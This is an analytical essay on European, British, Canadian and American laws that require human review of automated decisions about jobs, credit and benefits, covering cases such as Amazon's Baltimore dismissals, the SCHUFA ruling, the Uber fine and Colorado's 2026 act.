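# Laws That Require Human Supervision of Automated Decisions, and the Public Preferences Behind Them

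## How law puts a person into an automated decision

Laws in Europe and the United States limit the decisions a machine may make alone about someone's job, benefits, insurance, liberty or safety. Most of these laws are human review rules, which require a person to make, confirm or, on request, reconsider a decision involving a machine. Related laws, called staffing rules, require a person to be present or on duty, whether or not that person decides anything. An automated decision is a decision about a person or a safety matter that software makes or largely determines. It is solely automated when no human takes a meaningful part. Europe has had a general rule against certain solely automated decisions since 1995, and France had one earlier. American rules vary by state and industry, and many are less than two years old.

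### A dismissal in Baltimore

A dispute at an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore involved the kind of decision such rules address. A worker complained about his dismissal to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles disputes between American employers and workers. On 4 September 2018, a lawyer for Amazon replied in a letter that the technology site The Verge later obtained. According to CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers*, the lawyer wrote that Amazon's tracking system generated warnings and terminations automatically, "without input from supervisors". Amazon had dismissed about 300 full-time workers, roughly a tenth of the site's workforce, for inefficiency in a little over a year. The system also counted "time off task", when a worker scanned no packages.

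KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* describes how managers asked workers each day about the gaps, such as a bathroom break, and could stop a warning if the answer satisfied them. According to the lawyer, the system fired workers by itself after several warnings. Amazon denied this, blamed an error by an outside lawyer, and said managers could intervene in dismissals. Neither account includes how often they did.

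A legislature could require human involvement in automated dismissals in several ways. It could require a supervisor to gather her own evidence about the worker and make the decision, treating the software's score as one item in the file. It could require a person to approve each dismissal the software proposes before it takes effect. It could let the dismissal take effect and give the worker an appeal to a human. Or it could have a person monitor a dashboard, with the power to stop a dismissal that will otherwise go through.

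These options differ a good deal in how much work they require. Three hundred dismissals in thirteen months is about one per working day, so signing off on each would have taken little work, while an independent inquiry into every warning would have taken a lot. An appeal takes even less work than sign-off, but it helps only workers who know they can ask for one, and it comes after they have lost the job. American bills include all of these options, often in wording that makes it unclear which one the drafters chose. In *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, a survey of such bills, Khan (2026) found terms including "oversight", "meaningful review", "affirmative review", "involvement" and "intervention", and asks whether they involve a person by default or only on request.

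A lawsuit of July 2026 involves the same disagreement. Twenty-six employees of Meta, which was cutting about 8,000 jobs, allege that the company used AI productivity scores to help pick them for layoffs while they were on medical, parental or family leave or had disabilities. Their complaint argues that nobody on leave can earn many of those scores (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*). Meta answers that people made the decisions. Judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs but found "serious questions going to the merits", with sworn statements in sharp conflict and no evidence yet to test them (Sellers, 2026, *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*). If the employees are right about the scores, the human's role matters a lot, because a manager would have to open an employee's file, rather than just approve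 a ranked list, to see that a low score covers months of maternity leave.

### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers loosely describe these positions as having a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define the two terms by cause and effect. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without her contribution. She is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but she can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux call the first position a gate and the second a switch.

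In practice, a supervisor is in the loop if a worker keeps his job until she approves the dismissal, and on the loop if the dismissal takes effect when she does nothing. An older scale of automation ranks systems by how much authority the machine has, and two neighbouring levels on it look nearly alike. At one, the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next, it acts unless the human objects within a set time. Baum and Laux point out that the human's causal role is different in kind at these two levels. This matters a lot for a busy supervisor, because a dismissal she overlooks goes ahead only at the second level.

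Under this test, a person whose signature is required is in the loop, even if signing is routine. Appeals are harder to classify because the decision has already taken effect without the reviewer, but she may be able to undo it. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) use a broader definition in *Humans in the Loop*, a study of how American and European law treats these systems. They count anyone involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm, including someone who is merely able to intervene. They deliberately do not require that the person be effective, because they want to describe the law as it is, and the law often gives people roles they cannot perform.

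Whether a human is in the loop also depends on which decision is meant, so a company and its critic can both be telling the truth about "human involvement" while talking about different decisions. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lift. If the task is moving the car to the requested floor, the lift has been fully automatic since the operators left. If the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger is in the loop every time. In Baltimore, managers were on the loop for warnings, since a warning went out unless they stopped it. In the process the lawyer's letter describes, nobody was on the loop for the dismissal that followed. If the loop covers the whole warehouse, many people are involved, including whoever set the productivity target.

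Neither position guarantees that the supervisor thinks about the decision. Someone who approves forty dismissals in ten minutes is in the loop, but she is rubber-stamping, which means approving machine outputs without judging them. Even conscientious people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. Legislators who want more than a signature ask for meaningful human review, which means review by someone with the authority, information, competence and time to reach a different result. An override occurs when the reviewer substitutes her own result for the machine's. Baum and Laux rightly distinguish a supervisor's place in the process from her ability to do any good there, which depends on her training, her workload and how her employer treats supervisors who disagree with the software.

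### What law reserves for people

Dismissals are a small part of the field. *Human-by-Law* (Rinehart, 2026), an essay for the free-market think tank American Enterprise Institute, sorts the legal advantages of humans over machines into five categories.

The strongest legal requirements govern who may act. An occupational licence closes a field to anyone without one, and a machine cannot qualify. Rinehart's example is a federal court in North Carolina that upheld the state's restriction on drone operators, whose maps and models counted as surveying without a licence. The restriction in that case applied to human operators, so licences can exclude people as well as software. Other laws govern who must be present. Rhode Island requires grocers to staff one checkout for every three self-checkouts, and federal rules cover the crews of freight trains. Some laws govern who decides, so a doctor must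 make the final diagnosis even if an AI system has summarised all the evidence. Others govern who controls the machine. Commercial aircraft must carry a pilot and copilot, although automated systems often do the flying. Finally, some laws govern who bears responsibility. A broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities, must supervise its trading algorithms and answer for them.

Only the third of these is plainly a human review rule. The Rhode Island rule is purely about staffing, since the cashier reviews nothing. The pilot rule is a mixed case. The law requires pilots on board, and they are on the loop while the autopilot flies and in the loop when they land by hand. Rinehart groups all five because he is interested in how much they will slow the economic effects of AI, and the grouping makes sense for that purpose. But it is too coarse for judging whether a rule is worth having, because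 an argument for one rule may not apply to another. For example, the argument that a doctor should have the final word because she may notice what the software missed doesn't apply to the cashier.

Some of these laws reserve a task for humans even though their drafters weren't choosing between humans and machines. Two international road traffic conventions, from 1949 and 1968, require every vehicle to have a driver, and prescription laws list the professions that may prescribe. Crootof and colleagues count such provisions as implicit requirements for a human, and the conventions may well bind makers of driverless cars. But the delegates of 1949 were not rejecting software, so their treaty is poor evidence that anyone prefers a human driver. Laws written with computers in mind are better evidence of a preference for humans.

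### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

The European line of these laws began with France's 1978 data law. In the French Senate's text, the first article requires computing to serve every citizen. The second prohibits courts from basing any decision that involves an appraisal of human conduct on automated processing that produces a profile of the person. According to Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014), in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, the act also prohibits other automated decisions with legal effects, subject to exceptions, and became the model for Article 15 of the European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive. The European Commission had given its reason for such a rule in 1992, stating that data processing may assist a decision, but "human judgment must have its place".

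Article 15 gave people a right that *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) calls qualified. Zuiderveen Borgesius, following Bygrave's later work, lists four conditions for it to apply. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, the data must be used to evaluate personal aspects of the individual, and the outcome must have legal or otherwise significant effects. The article's first example of a personal aspect is "performance at work". If the Baltimore dismissals had happened in Europe, they would have met all four conditions on the lawyer's account. On Amazon's account, the second condition is doubtful, and one manager's power to intervene might have been enough to put the dismissals outside the rule.

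The qualifications were generous to firms. An insurer could let software refuse a customer if it had suitable safeguards, and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought it might be enough to list a telephone number on the website that the customer could call to ask a human to reconsider. People also had a right to learn the logic behind a decision, but this was of limited use because they first had to find out that software had made the decision, and firms could claim trade secrecy. Nineteen years after the provision was adopted, he found that it was "hardly ever applied in practice". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still kept the rule, as Article 22. A human review rule can therefore remain law for decades with little enforcement and, as far as one can tell, little public demand for enforcement, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring what the public wants from what the law requires.

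### Voters and jurors

Public preferences can keep a human in the process through voters and jurors. Voters influence the legislatures and regulators that make rules for every deployer (the organisation that uses an automated system to make decisions about people) before anything has gone wrong. Jurors decide individual cases after someone has been harmed, and their verdicts affect how expensive it is for deployers to do without a human.

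Voters can influence these laws through the legislators they elect. The California Senate passed SB 947, a bill against dismissal by software alone, by 29 votes to 9, according to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026), and the governor signed it on 30 September 2026, as SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) reports. Such a vote is less clear as evidence of what voters want, because organised groups campaign on both sides. Khan observes that unions regard these provisions as vital protection against job loss, and that many of the bills are backed by coalitions that include professional associations, civil society organisations and consumer groups, while opponents lobby hard against AI regulation of any kind. Surveys and experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary voters wanted what these groups wanted, and whether they would still want it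 if it raised prices or slowed a benefit claim.

The risk of liability before a jury can keep a human in a decision even when no statute requires one. If a diagnostic program suggests the wrong illness and a physician goes along with it, the physician is more likely than the developer to be liable, Crootof and colleagues write, though the law is unsettled. Developers therefore have a reason to keep a physician in the process. The maker of one system that diagnoses without a human carries malpractice insurance because no physician is there to bear the liability. The incentive to include a human exists whether or not the human improves the decision. Madeleine Elish, a researcher on human-robot interaction, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for a system that he or she barely controls. Liability can also discourage human involvement. If the law comes to expect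 a standard of care that only an algorithm can meet, keeping a human in the process becomes expensive.

Jurors and voters may be the same people, but they face different questions. A voter can ask whether software should be allowed to dismiss workers at all. A juror hears about one injured patient, one hospital and one decision, and must settle who was at fault and what damages to award. Someone could well want a doctor in charge when voting and then, as a juror, blame the doctor for overruling a machine that was right. A statute also stays in force until it is repealed, even if public support for it has faded, while each new jury brings its members' current views.

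The jury route is also narrower. Civil juries are mainly an American institution, and even there many disputes never reach one. The Meta employees' claims, for example, are going to arbitration. In Houston in 2017, a judge, not a jury, accepted the due-process argument of teachers whose jobs depended on a secret scoring formula. Jurors still have influence beyond the cases they decide, because a firm that fears a jury may settle, buy insurance or hire a reviewer long before any trial.

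People who study these rules disagree about what they are for. Some hold that the rules protect legitimate values, such as being heard by someone who can understand and answer for a decision. Others accept that aim but think human reviewers cannot fully achieve it. A third group considers the rules make-work, meaning labour that a rule requires even though it is worth less than its cost to the people it is meant to serve. Public preferences bear on all three views, but only if voters and jurors do in fact want a human in these decisions. If they do, two questions remain: whether that preference keeps the rules in place, and whether it would justify them even where the human does not improve the decision.

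## What European, British and Canadian law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR is Europe's most general human review rule. It has applied since May 2018 to private firms and most public bodies, whatever they are deciding. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for the makers and deployers of certain systems, but its rules on human oversight have not yet taken effect. Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it with a looser rule. Canada's directive for federal departments requires a human to make the decision only when the stakes are high.

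### Article 22 step by step

Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person has the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that this right depends on three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. These conditions are close to those in the 1995 Data Protection Directive. Software that rejects job applicants without a recruiter's involvement meets all three, but software that chooses which advertisement someone sees generally fails the third because the choice affects the person too little.

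The article does not specify how much a human must do before a decision stops being solely automated. The Dutch data protection authority proposed draft guidance on this in March 2025. According to PPC Land, a trade publication on digital marketing, the draft requires assessors to have real authority to overrule the software and to use that authority when a case calls for it, rather than rubber-stamp the software's output.

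If all three conditions hold, the decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. It is debatable whether automation is ever "necessary" for a contract, since a human could nearly always make the decision instead. A lender has a better case if it answers thousands of online applications a night than if it answers ten a week. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records or ethnic origin, face tighter limits.

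Even under an exception, a firm that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A national law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards, and the CJEU held that these include the same three rights. Article 22 therefore ordinarily requires someone to take a meaningful part before a decision takes effect, but under an exception software may decide alone, and a human reconsiders only if the person asks. PPC Land cites a survey in which nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they could ask.

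The phrase "right not to be subject" also left it unclear whether people had to object before the rule protected them. The CJEU decided that they do not. Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a firm can break it even if nobody complains.

### When a score counts as the decision

That ruling concerned SCHUFA, a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough account of how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

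If the Court had accepted this, credit scoring could have fallen outside Article 22. SCHUFA would have owed OQ no explanation, because it had decided nothing. The lender might have owed her one but could not have given it, because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates a score. The Court avoided this result by treating the calculation of the score as a decision in itself when a lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse consumers in almost all cases. As MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains, the German court still had to settle whether the score had played that determining role for OQ, whether an exception applied, and whether SCHUFA met its conditions.

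After the ruling, it is harder to satisfy Article 22 by adding a person at the end of the process. A bank clerk who turns down everyone below a cut-off takes part in the refusal, but the score has already determined the outcome. The law is less clear when the lender relies less on the score. The Court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply, and "almost all cases" is an extreme example. If a bank refuses 70% of low scorers after a clerk has read their files, both the bank and a refused applicant could cite the judgment.

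The Court's reasoning also depended on three parties being involved. When an employer scores its own workers, as Amazon did in Baltimore, a single firm holds both the score and the reasons for it, so the gap in legal protection is smaller. A dismissed worker in Europe would probably do better to argue that no manager was meaningfully involved in the decision.

In February 2025 the CJEU considered what a firm must explain about an automated decision. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press summary of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, describes a mobile phone operator that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". The duty to give that information applies to decisions under Article 22, so the case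 suggests that an effect can be significant even when little money is at stake.

According to the CJEU, the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. The Court suggested that a firm could describe how far different data would have changed the result. For instance, a phone company might tell a customer that she would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill.

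Firms can no longer withhold information simply by claiming trade secrecy, a defence that had weakened the 1995 rule. They must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much of it the person may see. National law may not impose a blanket ban on access whenever a trade secret is involved. These rules affect how well human review works, because a customer who doesn't know which entry counted against her can't say which one is wrong. The employee who hears her complaint can't identify the error either if he sees only the score.

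Article 22 has received more attention than its neglected 1995 predecessor. PPC Land reports that Austria's regulator found automated credit scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025, that a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores that November, and that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before site visits.

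### The Uber fine

The largest penalty so far under Article 22 also came in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for cutting drivers off from its app without human involvement. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection regulator, traces the case to a complaint filed in 2020 by the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took over the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

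From 2018 to 2022, Uber's system temporarily deactivated drivers when it detected possible fraud or when their customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Drivers lost their income from Uber while deactivated. The Dutch authority found that these decisions were fully automated, that Uber had told drivers too little about them, and that Uber has since stopped the violations.

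Uber disputes much of this and has appealed. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports Uber's defence that suspensions for fraud were usually brief, that it has never automated permanent deactivations, and that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute a suspension. The suspected frauds included taking needless detours to inflate fares and accepting trips that drivers did not intend to complete. Uber considers the fine disproportionate because few drivers lost their accounts. It says that in 2021 it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings.

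Some of these arguments are stronger than others. Article 22 did not apply to the permanent deactivations if people made those decisions, which is a factual question the appeal will have to settle. Uber's argument that the suspensions were too short to have significant effects looks weaker, since a full-time driver may need that week's fares to pay the rent. The chance to dispute a suspension helps Uber least, because the law requires that safeguard when an exception applies, and Uber would still need an exception. The 126 drivers in one year are a small group for a fine of this size, but the figure leaves out everyone Uber suspended for suspected fraud.

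The authority based the amount on Uber's turnover. PPC Land puts the company's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion and the fine at 1.85% of it, against a legal maximum of 4%. Uber may never pay the full sum, since courts have annulled, or companies are still contesting, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines that regulators have announced. Fines are also rare and slow. The Dutch authority imposed one in 0.03% of its cases between 2018 and 2023, and the French drivers waited six years. A company that automates dismissals in Europe therefore faces a small chance of a very large penalty many years later.

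### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

The AI Act addresses human involvement by regulating AI systems as products. It applies to "high-risk" systems, including many that employers use to hire and manage workers, lenders use to score consumers, insurers use to price life and health cover, and public agencies use to decide on benefits. Some tools that assist judges also count as high-risk.

Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or market them under their own name, to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The Act lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. If a company uses software to rank job applicants, for example, the recruiter overseeing it must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its rankings correctly, and stay alert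 to automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. She must also be able to disregard or reverse a ranking, decide not to use the software at all, and halt it with a stop button or similar control.

Article 26 covers the deployer, in this example the company doing the hiring. The deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system performs, and suspend its use if it presents a risk. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work. A company that breaches either article can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small firms.

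The two articles come close to describing meaningful human review. They cover the overseer's authority, information and competence, but neither sets a minimum time per case or limits how many cases she handles. Regulators or courts might read "support" as covering her workload.

The larger difference from Article 22 is that the AI Act generally requires only that a human be able to step in, not that a human decide anything. A hiring system that rejects applicants by itself can comply with Article 14 if a trained recruiter watches it and can stop it, even if she never does. In Baum and Laux's terms, she may be on the loop throughout. Article 14 puts people in the loop only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police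 and border authorities.

The same hiring system could still break Article 22 of the GDPR, because the rejections are solely automated and significant. The two laws apply together, and each covers cases that the other doesn't. Article 22 stops applying once a person is meaningfully involved in the decision, and it sets no requirements for the design of the software that informs that person. The AI Act still applies then, so it covers the much more common arrangement in which software recommends and a human decides. But an applicant who wants a person to reconsider her rejection needs the GDPR, because a stop button on the recruiter's screen doesn't help her.

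These duties were to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal in early May 2026, and national ambassadors confirmed it on 13 May (Digital Watch, *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*). The obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates (Barczentewicz 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*). There is therefore no record yet of how Article 14 works in practice.

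### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

A separate part of the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR, has moved more slowly. The Commission proposed to turn Article 22 from a right into a list of conditions under which a firm may let software decide alone. The proposal would also settle the argument about the contract exception by allowing an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This reasoning appears in a recital, or explanatory passage, in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026).

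The Commission presented this change as a way to improve legal certainty, but it would also have changed the outcome of some cases. Uber, for example, could have argued that suspending drivers automatically was necessary to perform its contracts with them, without having to explain why an employee couldn't make the decision. It would still have had to inform the drivers and give them access to a human afterwards. Dropping the word "right" might also have mattered, since the CJEU had interpreted the old wording as a prohibition.

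The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, at first rejected the idea and deleted the whole amendment in its February 2026 draft. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft*. It had feared that the amendment would make it easier for firms to justify automated decisions by pointing to a contract.

A later draft, dated 21 May, reversed part of the amendment. According to Barczentewicz, it rewrote Article 22 more broadly but restored the phrase "right not to be subject", and with it the basis for the CJEU's prohibition. The point about contracts remained only in a recital, which can guide a court but doesn't bind it. The draft would also require the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, to specify criteria for these decisions. Barczentewicz, who had supported much of the Commission's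 package, objects that this returns the question to the regulators whose strict readings prompted the reform.

The governments agreed on a common position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they must now negotiate with the European Parliament. Until both adopt the same text, Article 22 remains law in its 2016 form, as the CJEU has interpreted it.

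### Britain's move from prohibition to permission

Britain has already done much of what the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. Article 22A has a similar trigger, a significant decision with "no meaningful human involvement". The British statute therefore now contains the word "meaningful", which EU regulators had to add through guidance. When judging whether involvement is meaningful, a firm must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

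EU law prohibits significant, solely automated decisions unless they fit one of the three exceptions, while British law generally allows them if the firm has an ordinary legal ground for using the data and provides the safeguards in Article 22C. The firm must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22B keeps the prohibition, with exceptions, for decisions that use sensitive data.

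This means that a ride-hailing company in London may use software to suspend a driver on suspicion of fraud. The company can rely on its legitimate interest in preventing fraud, as long as it weighs that interest against the driver's. It no longer needs his consent, a law that authorises the suspension, or an argument that automation is necessary for the contract. The driver can insist on speaking to a human, but by then he has already stopped earning, and the rule helps him much less if the human takes three weeks to reply.

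A reasonable argument for the British approach is that most automated decisions go uncontested, so a firm that reviews only the disputed ones can spend more time on each. Like any appeal, though, this approach corrects errors only for people who know they can object and do so.

British ministers can also adjust the rule without a new act. Article 22D lets them specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement and which effects are significant, and add further safeguards. Parliament must approve the regulations but can't amend them. A government could use this power to require that reviewers have enough time, or to declare a fairly light check sufficient.

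### Canada's levels of impact

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets the human's role according to the stakes of the decision. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, issued it in 2019. It covers federal departments that use software to make administrative decisions or to help officials make them, so it applies even when an official takes the last step. It is an internal government policy, not a statute, and doesn't apply to private firms or provincial governments.

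Before a department uses such a system, it must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The answers place the system on one of four levels. Level I decisions have little or no impact, and their effects are brief and reversible. Level II decisions have a moderate impact, and their effects are likely to be brief and reversible. Level III decisions have a high impact that is hard to reverse, and Level IV decisions have a very high impact that is irreversible. Software may decide without a human directly involved at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

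A department could therefore fully automate decisions on small travel grants but would need an official to decide whether to end someone's disability pension. Article 22 has a single threshold, which is whether the decision is significant. Because the directive has multiple levels, other duties can also increase with the stakes, including outside review of the system and the detail of the explanation a person receives.

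The scoring is the weak point, because the department that wants the system fills in the questionnaire. Each project receives a percentage for its risks, and Level III begins just above 50%. If the department has taken most of the precautions on a separate list, such as consulting experts and testing the data for bias, the assessment deducts 15% from the risk score. A project at 58% would drop from Level III to Level II, and a human would no longer have to make the final decision. This is defensible if the precautions prevent more errors than an official would catch, but harder to defend if the official was there to answer the person losing a benefit, which consultation and testing can't do.

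## What American states require in jobs, insurance and consumer decisions

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 22. State legislatures have mostly written human review rules one field at a time, and Khan finds them concentrated in healthcare, education, the public sector, journalism, critical infrastructure and criminal justice. Colorado is the main exception. Its act of May 2026 covers jobs, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare, education and public benefits. California has a new law on dismissals and separate privacy rules for consumer decisions. Several states also restrict the software that health insurers use to refuse treatment.

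### Four types of statute

Khan sorts these laws and bills into four types. The simplest type requires human review but leaves the reviewer's role vague. Kentucky's SB 4, a 2025 law on public agencies, makes human review of an algorithmic decision depend on the level of risk or the use. Virginia passed a law the same year that requires human involvement in critical criminal justice decisions. Some bills of this type offer an exemption in return for review. For instance, a healthcare provider doesn't have to disclose that AI drafted a document if a person has looked it over, and Khan points out that even a cursory look could be enough. A Connecticut rule requires only disclosure. Since October 2026, employers there must state in their legal notices of mass layoffs whether AI was involved, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*.

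Khan's second type, "worker-in-command" provisions, gives workers the right to reject, modify or override a machine's output. All but one of her examples were still bills when she wrote in August 2026. The exception is New York's SB 8451, which she describes as a 2025 law, although the original version was the one that would have let media workers approve, deny or modify AI-generated content. The federal Right to Override Act would let nurses and doctors depart from clinical software when they judge that doing so is best for the patient. California's AB 2575 would protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm, which directly addresses the moral crumple zone. Another California bill, SB 1011, would give workers in critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override a model. An earlier version would also have banned performance targets that push workers to accept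 the model's recommendations. Dropping that ban weakened the bill considerably, because workers will soon stop overriding the model if their ratings fall each time they do.

Laws of the third type give more weight to a person's own evaluation. California's SB 947, now enacted, requires an employer to corroborate some automated findings before firing or disciplining a worker. A Washington bill, SB 5956, would bar schools from disciplining a student based on an algorithmic prediction unless someone had investigated independently.

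The fourth type bars machines from certain tasks. Texas's SB 815, a 2025 law, prohibits using algorithms to deny healthcare benefits. An Illinois nursing bill, SB 3702, lists tasks that AI could not perform, including triage and patient discharge decisions. Rhode Island's S 2197, a 2026 law, seems to belong here too, since it bars AI from replacing therapy but allows it to support therapists.

An override right mainly helps the professional who uses the software, while a corroboration duty helps the person the software has scored. Compliance is also easier to check for some types of requirement than for others. An inspector can find out fairly easily whether a program issued a denial, but it is much harder to find out whether a manager thought about the evidence before she agreed with a score.

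### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado's first broad law on these systems, SB 24-205 of 2024, never took effect. Its narrower replacement, SB 26-189, drops the earlier act's duty of reasonable care, compulsory risk-management programmes and impact assessments, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official summary and voting record, shows that the bill passed less than two weeks after it was introduced, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Some legislators may have voted for it mainly to get rid of the 2024 act, so the margins do not necessarily show enthusiasm for human review.

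Colorado's new act starts on 1 January 2027. It applies to technology that processes personal data and produces an output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, that "materially influences" a consequential decision. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. This trigger is broader than Article 22's because it can cover decisions in which a person took a meaningful part. For example, if a letting agent carefully considers a tenant's screening score before turning him down, the act still applies as long as the score affected the outcome.

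The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) contains an exclusion that could matter a lot as employers adopt chatbots. It leaves out tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. A recruiter could therefore ask a language model to condense 400 CVs into a paragraph each without triggering the act, but probably couldn't ask it to rank them. Yet a summary that omits an applicant's best job may hurt her as much as a low ranking would.

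A deployer must give notice where people encounter the system, and must explain the system's role within 30 days of an adverse outcome. The August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gave the example of a tenant who must pay a double deposit because software rates her risk of damaging the property at 82 out of 100. The landlord would have had to tell her the score and the personal data behind it. If the software has her rental history wrong, she can have it corrected. But Zweifel-Keegan notes that scores and predictions cannot be corrected, so if the data is accurate and she still thinks the score is unfair, she has to ask for human review.

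She can then request "meaningful human review" and reconsideration. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* lists four marks of the trained person who must carry it out:

- She has authority to approve, modify or override the decision.
- She considers the relevant primary evidence.
- She does not default to the system's output.
- She has enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations and the main factors behind it.

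Ogletree Deakins, another law firm, counts the training as a fifth. Either way, the definition is close to the fullest sense of meaningful review, except that it doesn't mention the reviewer's time.

The larger weakness is that a deployer owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A bank that refuses thousands of small loans a month could argue that an hour of an analyst's time costs more than each loan would earn. Legislators may have intended the qualifier for such cases. But deployers are also least likely to have involved a person in high-volume decisions, so the qualifier is most useful to firms whose customers have the most reason to ask for review.

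### The presumption that a score counted

It is hard for an outsider to prove that an automated score "materially influences" a decision. An applicant who scored 41 cannot know whether the recruiter would have rejected her anyway. Colorado's attorney general addressed this problem in rules adopted on 19 November 2026, which require the employer to produce the evidence.

Staney (2026) quotes the adopted text in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a commentary for recruiters. Under Rule 6.2, an output that ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision if the deployer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". In the rules' hiring example, a manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each one's AI score. The presumption applies because she saw the score, but she can probably rebut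 it with evidence of her review. She can't rebut it if she hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

Under the rules, an employer can offer as rebuttal evidence that the decider independently reviewed substantial information other than the output, and that she had the reasonably necessary time, the authority and the expertise to do so. Evidence that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the output also helps. Time is missing from the statute's definition of a reviewer, but it counts here, at the earlier stage of deciding whether the act covers the tool.

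The wording changed considerably during drafting. The August draft offered two standards, both with a presumption that deployers could rebut, and Byte Back (2026) found that they differed mainly in how hard rebuttal would be. The department chose the one that was easier to rebut. Its October draft applied the presumption when the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the outcome was consistent with it. The US Chamber of Commerce objected that this "conflates correlation with causation" (Crenshaw 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The presumption would cover a trained reviewer who reached the tool's conclusion on independent grounds, so the more accurate the tool, the more often it would apply to honest reviewers. Consumer advocates wanted stronger rules, which EPIC, a privacy group, requested jointly with two other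 groups.

The Chamber was right that agreement between a decision and the output is poor evidence on its own that the output influenced the decision. The adopted presumption depends on whether the decision-maker saw the output, and the employer can now cite disagreement with the output in its favour. This answers the Chamber's complaint but probably covers more decisions, because an employer that saw a score and ignored it must also be ready to prove that. I think it is defensible to put this burden on the employer, since only the employer has the interview notes.

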